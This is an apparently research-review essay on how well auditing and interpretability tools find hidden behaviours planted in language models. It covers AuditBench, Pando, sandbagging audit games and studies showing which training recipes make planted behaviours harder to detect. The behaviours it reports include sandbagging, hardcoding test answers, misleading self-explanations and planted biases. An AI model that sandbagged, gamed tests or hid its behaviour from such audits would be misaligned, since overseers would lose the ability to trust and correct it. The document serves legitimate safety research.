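Agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs with text completion available, the agent never called it. When agents had prefilling, they often forced the target to begin its response with words it would probably have used anyway. The scaffolded versions did better because they generated many varied inputs without relying on the agent to produce them.

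Noisy tools also distract agents from strategies that would have worked. Steering towards honesty made targets admit to faults they did not have, and agents wasted time investigating them. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents that could only chat. The agents with summaries found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found the concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

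Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out what the behaviour is. One target wrote fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are clearly relevant to anyone who already knows the behaviour, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Black-box evidence had the same problem. Agents read in Petri's summaries that one target became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and mistook this for flattery.

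In psychometric terms, the test without an agent measures whether a tool's output contains information about the construct. A sign-off depends on the conclusion an investigator draws from that output, and the gap shows that evidence that the output is informative cannot replace evidence that the investigator's conclusion is correct. The gap may narrow as agents improve, because Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the researchers chose it and a more capable agent might use the same tools better.

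### Newer tools on the same targets

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an adapter, a small add-on to a model's weights that makes the model describe its own behaviour. They first planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama, then trained one adapter across these copies to report whatever each had learned. They then attached it to the AuditBench targets, which were not used in its training. The investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool at the time and 44% for the best of the earlier white-box tools. These figures predate the corrected KTO models, so they are not directly comparable with the 58.0% for text completion.

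An adapter can also report something false. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested introspection adapters on seven planted behaviours and found that they missed some and consistently reported wrong ones instead. The paper's own adapter detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of these false reports, but it requires the data used to train the target model, which an outside auditor may not have.

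Honesty steering, the most harmful tool in AuditBench, has since improved greatly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used new contrasting texts to compute the steering vector and a different rule for applying it. With these changes, the investigator succeeded in about 83 to 91% of runs on the document-trained targets, compared with 42 to 44% without steering and 35 to 39% with the original steering tool. A poor result in AuditBench is therefore evidence against one version of a tool and does not show that the underlying method is useless. The paper did not report results for the transcript-trained targets, which were the hardest for the other tools.

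### The elicitation confounder

Steering helps when it makes a target admit to its behaviour, but an auditor might get the same admission by asking a better question. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *elicitation confounder*. If black-box questions could have revealed the behaviour, a white-box tool's apparent uplift may come from better questioning, and its success does not show that the auditor needed to read or change activations.

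One benchmark controls how much a model reveals. Each target model makes yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, called fields, according to a hidden decision tree. For example, a target might decide whether to buy a car using fields such as its colour and year. A similar rule for Wayfarer could be to recommend Aldera flights when the fare is below £300 and other airlines' flights only when it is below £150. This rule has a depth of two because it uses two fields, airline and fare.

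The researchers trained the targets in three ways. Some learned to follow each decision with an accurate explanation, such as "yes, because the airline is Aldera and the fare is below £300". Others learned to give a misleading explanation that named only irrelevant fields, such as the departure time. The rest learned to decide without explaining. The benchmark has 20 targets for each combination of the three training methods, three subjects and four depths, making 720 in total. All are based on the small language model Gemma 2 2B.

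For each target, an agent saw ten random inputs with the target's decisions. In most conditions, it also saw the output of one tool on the same ten inputs. One language model used this material to write a rule, and another applied the rule to the 90 inputs the agent hadn't seen. The score was the share of the target's decisions that the rule predicted. Because every agent had the same ten examples, a difference in scores could not come from one agent asking better questions than another.

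### A limit on what a white-box signal can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on uplift. Let D be the examples, V the target's explanation, W the output of the white-box tool, X a new input and Y the target's decision on it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I(Y; W | D, V, X) is *conditional mutual information*. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. It cannot exceed that person's uncertainty without the tool. If Wayfarer accurately explains its whole rule, that uncertainty is zero, so the right-hand side is also zero and no tool can improve the best predictor.

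Unless the information is close to zero, the limit allows quite large uplift. An uplift of 5 percentage points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of information, whereas the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. The formula is therefore more useful for showing when uplift is impossible than for estimating its size.

The left-hand side shows that extra information never hurts an ideal predictor, which can ignore it. Real agents can be distracted by the tools they are given, as AuditBench shows, so their measured uplift can be negative.

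### Results from 720 hidden rules

The table gives the share of decisions that agents predicted correctly. RelP, which Li and Subramani used to find circuits, here scores how much each field mattered. The 90% confidence intervals are about ±2 percentage points.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Accurate explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
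| The target's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When explanations were accurate, asking the target worked better than any white-box tool. When explanations were absent or misleading, the two gradient-based methods improved on the examples alone by roughly 3 to 5 points. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing never beat the examples alone by more than half a point, and circuit tracing was sometimes worse. Agents that read misleading explanations named irrelevant fields more often than chance.

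The gradient methods were better at identifying the fields than at recovering the whole rule. Zhong and colleagues scored the identification of fields with *F1*, which combines the share of named fields that were correct with the share of correct fields that the agent named. Without explanations, RelP raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. For rules with four fields, it raised F1 from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%, because the agent still didn't know the exact thresholds. The fields might be enough for an auditor, since learning that Wayfarer's choice depends on the airline's name would be a serious finding even if the auditor never discovered the £300 limit.

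The researchers also wrote an ordinary program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and took a majority vote. It had no access to the target's internals, but it was designed for this kind of rule. It scored 77.1% without explanations, close to the plain gradient, and 78.5% with misleading ones, close to RelP. Some of the measured uplift may therefore come from helping a language model do what a careful search of the examples could do without white-box access. In a real audit, nobody would know the form of the rule, so this program would not be available.

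The tools mattered most when examples were scarce. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead grew to about 10 points in the conditions without an accurate explanation. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the method. Its 78 experiments raised accuracy by another 1 to 2 points, but its attempts to use SAE features, attention weights and other internal signals did not help.

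### What the tools were measuring

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gave to five fields across 80 car-buying models. They split the variance in these scores into parts. One part depends on the field itself, for example if a tool always scores "colour" higher than "fuel type". Another depends on the field's value, such as red or blue. A third depends on whether the target's hidden rule uses the field, which is what an auditor needs to know.

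| Tool | Which field it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens mostly reflected the input, so it would give "colour" much the same score in a model that bases its decisions on colour as in one that ignores it. This is a failure of discriminant evidence, which could be measured directly because the rules were known. The SAE scores depended on none of the three. In a separate test across all ten fields, scores from both gradient methods separated the fields in the rule from the others with an AUROC above 0.79, while SAE scores were at chance.

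These results fit the distinction between information a model holds and information it uses, because gradients come closer to measuring use. But gradients only help if the relevant field is in the input, as it always is in Pando. The saliency methods in the image studies had the same limitation.

Pando and AuditBench both found that SAEs and the logit lens add little for an investigator. Their results on the remaining tools cannot be checked against each other, because AuditBench did not include gradient-based saliency methods and Pando did not include activation oracles. Pando's target models are also small and have artificially neat rules, and its agents could not choose their own questions. Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool's failure in such an easy setting is still informative, since a real audit is likely to be harder.

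### False alarms in the sandbagging games

Every target in AuditBench and Pando has something to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team led by the UK AI Security Institute gave a blue team five models, only two of which sandbagged. The red team had trained two of the other three to have harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to provoke false alarms. The blue team could question the models and use probes in the first phase, and could also train them in the next.

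| | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging models flagged | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Sound models flagged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the next, catching a different sandbagging model each time. It also put a 95% probability of sandbagging on a model that was not sandbagging. That model was a copy of a small model the team already knew to be harmless, and the copy differed only in having extra layers that did nothing.

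Probes for deception gave some of the best evidence in the first phase. Across many tests, their scores were clearly higher for one sandbagging model, but the blue team missed this model because it did not trust the probes enough. The team had reasons for doubt. The probes also responded to double negatives and repeated answer options. On the other sandbagging model, their scores were no higher when the model was underperforming than when a password had unlocked its full ability. One sound model looked suspicious only because the blue team had compared its scores with those from a small set of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared with a larger set.

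Training on a single correct answer was the most effective technique. It restored the hidden ability of both sandbagging models, although the blue team ran out of time to try it on the one it missed. But it also raised a sound model's score on a science test by 10 points, and the blue team continued to suspect that model. After the game, when they knew the answers, the researchers found some suspicious features with SAEs, but it was unclear whether a blue team could have used these features without more false alarms.

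Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from so few models and a single blue team. Shenoy and colleagues later applied an introspection adapter to the same two sandbagging models. It reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench targets that do not sandbag. This is a real difference, but the adapter did not identify how either model sandbagged, and a single report would be weak evidence of sandbagging.

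### Why sensitivity is not enough for a sign-off

A method with a high success rate on planted behaviours can also have a high rate of false alarms. Prasanna and colleagues gave a language model, the auditor, answers from a target model and asked it to describe the target's hidden behaviour or conclude that there was none. The targets included AuditBench models and the original Llama, which had no planted behaviour. One prompt instructed the target not to deny having a goal. With 50 answers collected under that prompt, the auditor described the planted behaviour exactly in 62% of draws from the AuditBench models, but it concluded that the original Llama had a hidden behaviour in 92% of draws. Under two less forceful prompts, it made this error in about half of draws.

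Most of the false reports were vague claims that Llama wanted to keep users engaged. A human auditor might dismiss them, but Llama itself made such claims when pressed to name a goal, and they partly matched two AuditBench behaviours (forming emotional bonds with users and promoting itself). An investigator with ten guesses could so get credit for a lucky match. Sheshadri and colleagues could have measured how often this happens by running their agent on the original Llama and comparing its guesses with all 14 behaviours. They used the original model only to check how often it shows each behaviour without being trained to.

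| Study | Models without the behaviour | What they show about false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test-writing agent | Yes | Whether a test for a specified behaviour separates altered from unaltered models |
| AuditBench | Only as a baseline for behaviour | Nothing about the agent or its tools |
| Pando | None, since every target has a rule | How often agents name the wrong fields |
| Sandbagging games | Three sound models in the final game | That false alarms are common, but not their rate |
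| Prasanna and colleagues | The original Llama and a copy trained on a harmless model's answers | How often one auditor reports a behaviour in these two models |

Suppose a tool flags 58% of the copies of Wayfarer that favour an airline. A flag is strong evidence of favouritism if the tool flags only 2% of the unbiased copies, but if it also flags 58% of those, neither a flag nor the absence of one is evidence either way. The engineers need both rates to work out how likely a problem is after an audit.

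AuditBench is also limited as a basis for sign-off because its agent must always submit ten guesses, so it can never report that it found nothing. The 58% success rate measures how well the agent can name a behaviour that is present, but a developer deciding on a release needs to know how often the agent would clear a faulty model and how often it would block a sound one. Wayfarer's engineers could measure both by allowing "nothing found" as an answer and mixing biased copies with unbiased ones. Some of the unbiased copies should be trained to have harmless oddities, such as making frequent puns, because an investigator who has learned only to detect extra training would flag those too.

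## Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Researchers judge an auditing tool by whether it finds a behaviour they planted in a model. The planted behaviour is their criterion, and a criterion can be flawed, like the psychiatrist's rating in Cronbach and Meehl's example. Planted behaviours avoid that flaw because the researchers know what they trained into the model. But the researchers don't know whether a tool that finds a planted behaviour would also find one that nobody intended.

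If Wayfarer had come to favour Aldera by accident, the cause might have been enthusiastic reviews scattered through its training data, or human raters who happened to like replies that mentioned the airline. Engineers who plant the preference usually train the finished model further on a few thousand replies that all recommend Aldera. Both versions might recommend the same flights, but planting the preference could leave traces in the model that an accident would not, which would make tools look better than they are. It could also damage the model in ways that make some tools look worse.

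### Traces of narrow training

*Narrow fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on data about a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for its marks on text that had nothing to do with that subject. They ran each altered model and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary text. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer:

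δⱼ = average of (h_after − h_before) at token j

If the training had changed only how the model behaves in the relevant situations, these averages should have contained little information about it.

The researchers converted the averages into words with the logit lens and Patchscope. Patchscope inserts an activation into a prompt where each word is followed by a copy of itself, so the model outputs the word the activation most resembles. The researchers also steered models with the averages. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response mentioned "cozy cat coffee".

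They tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six to hide a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. Depending on the kind of model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the training. An AI agent then tried to work out what each model had been trained to do, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. A score of 2 usually meant the agent had identified the general subject, and higher scores required details.

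| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could send | Scored 2 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and steered replies from the activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Words and steered replies from the activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that never questioned the model thus did twice as well as one that could question it 50 times. Minder and colleagues treat these results as a warning about the models rather than a success for white-box auditing. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. When they compared some of the altered models with versions from before chat training, the difference also included everything the model had learned about being an assistant. The agent still did about as well, because the narrow training had left a much stronger trace than the rest.

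*Diff Mining* found a similar trace outside the activations, in the scores that models give to possible next tokens. The text was again unrelated to the training.

Such a trace shows an auditor the subject of the training more directly than the behaviour. Suppose the engineers find that Wayfarer's activations on a cake recipe have shifted towards words about airlines. A control copy trained on thousands of neutral descriptions of Aldera's routes would probably show a similar shift. A tool that relies on this trace might identify every copy with a planted preference but miss a preference that Wayfarer picked up from ordinary training.

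### Overfitting and its remedy

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training document concerns the same subject, so a model can improve its predictions by keeping that subject in its activations all the time. To test this, they removed the trace while the altered model read:

h′ = h_after − P(h_after − h_before)

where P keeps only the part of a difference that lies along δ. In all three models they tried, this made predictions worse on the documents used for training. In two of the three, it made predictions on ordinary text *better*, as one would expect if the models had learned to think of cakes when nobody had mentioned them. The third model's activations had changed so much that replacing them in almost any direction did some harm.

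To reduce this trace, the researchers mixed 40,000 documents about the false facts with up to 80,000 pages of ordinary web text. Adding only 4,000 pages made the trace much weaker, and with 40,000 pages no agent scored above 2 on average. But the models also learned the false facts less thoroughly, and substantially so in the case of a small Llama model. Some of the improvement in realism may therefore have come from planting a weaker behaviour, which would be harder to detect with any tool.

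### Sixty-one models with matched behaviour

Researchers can separate these explanations only by comparing models that show a behaviour equally often but acquired it in different ways. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 such models from OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, two small language models with about a billion parameters each. They planted three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions.

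They used up to seven training recipes for each behaviour. Three add the behaviour to a finished model. Two of these, training on transcripts and training on synthetic documents, are the methods AuditBench used. The third, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), uses pairs of replies to train the model to favour the reply with the behaviour over the one without it.

Each of these recipes had a second version with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. For the seventh recipe, *integrated DPO*, the researchers started from an earlier stage of OLMo, whose training data are public. They repeated the original preference training with the behaviour added to less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 pairs. This recipe comes closest to how a model might acquire a real preference without anyone noticing.

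The researchers adjusted the amount of data and the size of the training steps until the versions of each behaviour matched. In the main OLMo models, the false baking facts appeared in 23 to 31% of replies to relevant prompts, the Italian preference in 9 to 15%, and the submarines in 75 to 81%. In the models kept for the main analysis, each behaviour appeared in at most 1% of replies to unrelated prompts. The researchers also had an AI investigator read ordinary replies, and they excluded the submarine models trained on documents because the investigator could guess the behaviour without any white-box tool.

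Even when models showed a behaviour at matched rates, detection depended heavily on the training recipe. In one test, the researchers applied the logit lens to the difference between a model trained to mention submarines and its reference model. For the model trained on transcripts alone, 69% of the lens's probability fell on relevant words, compared with 3.4% for the integrated model, which mentioned submarines slightly more often. Integrated models were the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles and steering for nearly every behaviour and base model, although the ranking was different with the logit lens for the Italian food behaviour.

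Otherwise, the recipes had no reliable order of difficulty. A recipe that made one behaviour easy to find could make another hard to find, and changing the base model sometimes changed the ranking. Regenerating the submarine data with a language model made the behaviour harder to detect at the same rate. Shuffling the order of the training data had little effect, so the differences between recipes are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the researchers checked this only for the cake models, which were hard to read in any case.

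Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy that Minder and colleagues proposed, was also less dependable than they had found. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the behaviour clearly harder to detect in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. This result is harder to interpret because about 36% of the entries in a data set used for much of the mixing were duplicates.

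### Learning a behaviour second-hand

Szablewski and colleagues also produced 96 models by *distillation*, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's replies. The teachers were the models described above, plus some that only followed an instruction to show the behaviour. Each student started from the base model its teacher did not use, because a teacher can pass on traits through hidden patterns in its replies when the two models share a base.

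Activation oracles led an investigator to the behaviour in 41.1% of attempts on the original models and 16.3% on the students of trained teachers. The teacher's recipe mattered as well:

| Teacher's training | Success on its students |
|---|---|
| Transcripts | 28.9% |
| Synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Preference pairs, including integrated DPO | 5.6% |

Students of the ordinary DPO teachers were even harder to interpret than the integrated models (6.0% against 10.8%) and cost far less to produce. The researchers suggest that the unnatural style of the usual training texts leaves a signature. A student is trained only on the teacher's replies, where the behaviour appears among ordinary sentences, so it may learn the behaviour without the signature.

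A similar explanation would fit the integrated models, whose planted examples were a small part of a varied data set. The choice of reference model may also have contributed. Integrated models started from an earlier version of OLMo, so a comparison with that version includes the effects of the whole preference stage, which could obscure one small behaviour.

The study's models are tiny by current standards and their behaviours are harmless, so deception in a large model might look quite different. Most of the successful detections also required comparison with a reference model. An auditor may not have a version of Wayfarer from before it acquired the preference, particularly if the preference developed gradually.

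### Damage to the rest of the model

A model can show the planted behaviour at the right rate and be broken in other respects. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose checking three things before anyone uses a model to test a tool:

- **The behaviour.** It should appear often when its trigger is present and rarely when the trigger is absent.
- **General abilities.** The model should still do well on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality.
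- **Naturalness.** Its written reasoning should resemble the original model's, and its activations should not give away the training on unrelated text.

The last check uses the method of Minder and colleagues. For written reasoning, a language model tries to tell which of two models produced a solution to a maths problem. If it is right a fraction d of the time, the score is 2(1 − d), capped at 1. Guessing gives d = 0.5 and a perfect score of 1, while being right 75% of the time gives a score of 0.5.

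They applied these checks to 80 of the Pando targets, the small models with hidden decision rules, from the group trained to decide without explaining. The released versions had 86% of the original model's chat quality and scored only 0.47 for natural reasoning. When asked to explain its decision, one target gave no reason. This kind of damage makes questioning look less useful than it would be with an intact model, so white-box tools look better by comparison. Retraining the targets on the same rules with DPO restored much of what they had lost.

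Wang and colleagues also tested whether tools work better on models that keep more of their general ability, and found no correlation once they accounted for the simplicity of the hidden rules. Before that adjustment, general ability correlated with the success of every tool, but also with the success of an agent that saw only ten of the target's decisions and never interacted with it. The target's general ability could not have helped that agent. The correlations appeared because some hidden rules were simpler than they looked, and a simple rule is easier to guess and does less damage when trained into a model.

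Comparing each rule before and after retraining is fairer, because the rule stays the same. The logit lens improved most on the targets whose knowledge and chat quality recovered most. Changes in the health scores explained an additional 25% of the variance in the lens's improvement.

### Biased medical models

Wang and colleagues then planted three biases in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more often in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. Of 603 candidates, 163 showed their bias often enough with the trigger and rarely enough without it.

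Three recommendations follow from this work. The first is to use DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning, because models trained with DPO kept more of their medical accuracy for all three biases. Another is to average the altered weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_altered

In one model biased by age, the bias appeared as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, while the health scores moved closer to the original model's. At q = 0.6 or below, the bias became too rare. Across all the biases, averaging gave the highest combined scores, but the gains over plain DPO were small.

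Finally, they advise against mixing in chat data by default. It made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models copied the formatting of the added conversations. With one data set, bulleted lists appeared in 11.1% of solutions, up from 1.5% in the original model. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible, but they mixed in web pages to remove a trace that was plainly there, whereas the medical models had almost no trace to remove. Engineers can measure the trace before deciding whether to mix in other data.

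The medical biases were not consistently easier to find in healthier models. The Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, showed more of the race bias in models with higher medical accuracy (correlation +0.49), but less of the gender bias in models with better chat quality (−0.40). For an auditor without white-box tools, what the model wrote mattered more. The race bias appeared openly in 79% of the relevant reasoning and was the easiest to find, while the age bias appeared openly in 9% and was the hardest.

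### Two meanings of realism

Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often hides a behaviour from the tools. But Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the same models and found that those closest to the original model were the easiest to read with the logit lens. The lens's score correlated with general knowledge (+0.76), chat quality (+0.61) and natural reasoning (+0.58).

Szablewski and colleagues judge realism by how the behaviour got into the model, while Wang and colleagues judge it by how closely the finished model resembles the original in everything else. A model made by averaging weights can meet Wang and colleagues' standard, although real preferences don't arise that way. Szablewski and colleagues checked their distilled students for coherence but not for general ability, so a student might be hard to read and have lost much of its knowledge.

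These definitions cannot explain the whole conflict, because the integrated submarine model is realistic under both. The table shows the five submarine models based on OLMo. The last two columns give the share of the logit lens's probability that fell on relevant words. Szablewski and colleagues measured the first of these for the difference between each model and a reference model, and Wang and colleagues measured the second for each model alone.

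| Recipe | Rate of behaviour | Knowledge relative to original | Lens on the difference | Lens on the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 1.00 | 3.4% | 0.087% |
| DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 1.00 | 9.5% | 0.069% |
| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 1.00 | 20.8% | 0.070% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 0.92 | 16.2% | 0.016% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.98 | 68.7% | 0.016% |

The integrated model ranks last when the lens is applied to differences from a reference model, and first when it is applied to the model alone. Comparison with a reference model picks up what the training changed, so concentrated training on one subject stands out, an advantage the lens lacks when applied to the model alone. Wang and colleagues found no reliable correlation between a model's health and its readability with the lens on differences, or with activation oracles applied either to differences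 or to the model alone.

The positive correlations are also fragile. They come from 19 models, and the researchers attribute most of the effect to the gap between DPO and supervised fine-tuning. The readings are also tiny. Szablewski and colleagues estimated how high such readings go by chance by having the judge for one behaviour score models with another. Without a reference, no model exceeded that level at the middle layer, where nearly all of the signal in the last column arises. Random noise would be unlikely to match the training recipe so closely, but the lens may be detecting a side effect of DPO instead of an interest in submarines. The words "ships" and "defenders" counted as relevant and appeared for all five models. The fragment "/sub", which appeared only for the DPO models, could as easily come from a file path. Running the lens on OLMo before and after its ordinary preference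 training would help distinguish these explanations.

The stronger evidence indicates that realistic training makes behaviours harder to find, at least for tools that use a reference model. But the models whose behaviours are hardest to find aren't necessarily the most realistic, because damage to a model can also make its behaviours harder to read. Similarity to the original model is also an imperfect standard, since real training changes many things at once. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are only proxies, which developers could optimise without making a model more realistic. Neither group compared its planted behaviours with one that had arisen by accident, which would require tests on unaltered models.

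### What to require of a test set

An auditor who wants to know whether a tool would work on Wayfarer should ask for copies made with several training recipes. At least one copy should acquire the preference for Aldera during a broad stage of the original training, and another should be a student of a DPO-trained teacher. The copies should choose Aldera at about the same rate, say in 70 to 75 of 100 matched pairs of flights. Otherwise a tool might seem to fail on one recipe only because that recipe produced a weaker preference. AuditBench varied the training but did not match how often its models showed each behaviour. Repeating the test at several rates, which Szablewski and colleagues did not do, would be better still.

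The copies should also answer questions about baggage and visas as well as the original, and explain their choices in much the same style. As Sheshadri and colleagues point out, the copies must not reveal the preference just because someone asks about it. A copy trained on neutral text about Aldera would show whether the tool detects the preference or only that the training was about Aldera.

Evaluators should then report the results separately for each recipe and note whether the tool needed a reference model. Suppose a tool finds the preference in 18 of 20 copies trained on transcripts and in 2 of 20 copies that acquired it during the original preference training. The overall success rate of 50% describes neither group. If the auditor's main worry is that human raters taught Wayfarer to favour Aldera, the relevant result is 2 of 20.

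## Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Ordinary models do many odd things that nobody deliberately trained them to do. Researchers don't know the true causes of these behaviours, so they can't check an explanation against a known answer, as they can when they have planted the behaviour themselves. But they can use the explanation to predict what the model will do next, and see whether the prediction comes true.

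### Explanations as predictions

*Counterfactual simulatability* is the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict what a model will do when the input changes. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a user asks whether dolphins swim, and the model answers yes because "all aquatic animals swim". The user will then expect it to answer yes for starfish too. If it answers no, the explanation was misleading, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

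*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed measuring two qualities of a model's explanations. An explanation is *precise* if the predictions people draw from it match what the model does, and *general* if it allows predictions about many other inputs. If Wayfarer's explanation for recommending Aldera is that the fare was lower, anyone can swap the fares and check whether the recommendation changes. An explanation that Aldera was "the best choice for this trip" supports almost no predictions about other trips.

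People can often guess a model's behaviour without any explanation, so researchers need a baseline. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees the original input and the model's answer, then guesses how the model will answer a changed input. It guesses again with the explanation added, and any improvement is the explanation's uplift.

### How CHIVE finds and tests behaviours

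In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* applied this test to three interpretability tools, using a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). Each of the four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders or both, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

CHIVE works in four steps:

1. It gives a target model 4,714 prompts, about nine in ten of them from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
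2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each one it writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. After each edit the target writes 30 new responses, and another model answers the same yes-or-no question about each of them.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and CHIVE drops investigations that average below 8 out of 10.

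One investigation examined a programming mistake by Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. A user's script contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

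Further edits supported the idea that the names caused the errors. With the names "upper" and "lower", Gemma was wrong about 57% of the time, and with "range" and "offset" about 20%. Removing the rest of the script made little difference. Adding a comment that explained what the two parameters did lowered the error rate only to about 73%.

The researchers assume that many of the agent's explanations are partly wrong, so they use only the measured changes as ground truth. They take up to four claims from each investigation. Each claim is that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, count it as false if the change was at most 15, and discard it otherwise.

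The wide gap is sensible because 30 responses give only a rough estimate. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two samples of 30 has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a change of 15 points could easily be noise, but a change of 50 almost certainly isn't. The false claims are also hard to reject at a glance, because each describes an edit that the agent had thought worth trying.

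### Tools against the transcript

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also use one tool up to five times on the target's activations. With the activation oracle, it chose a passage and asked a question about it. With the natural-language autoencoder or the SAE, it chose up to 32 tokens at a time and received descriptions of the activations or the active features, respectively.

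The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma, including results for two other companies' models in the role of predictor.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

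No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The researchers also found no improvement on a second target, Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning. They still found none after restoring the claims that their quality filters had removed, which raised the number of Gemma claims to 4,433. When they varied the number of tool calls or tokens, Opus's AUROC differed from its transcript-only score by between −0.012 and +0.004. They also had Claude Fable 5 try to improve the prompts and settings overnight, but it found nothing that worked.

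Each tool reversed Opus's verdict on roughly 8 to 16% of claims, usually to "this edit will have no effect". With the autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

In one case the change was for the better. Gemma had recommended the model MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stated that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned MiniLM's limitation, so Opus correctly judged that the added statement was unlikely to help.

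In another case, Gemma had to call a tool that looks up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, and it supplied the channel name "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of a different tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen the name because it was famous and that changing the default would make no difference.

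Explicit statements of cause were rare in the tools' output. Among 479 true claims, the autoencoder's descriptions included a statement that the edited feature produced the behaviour for only three, or 0.6%. Checking every token instead of those Opus had selected raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions improved the AUROC by only 0.001.

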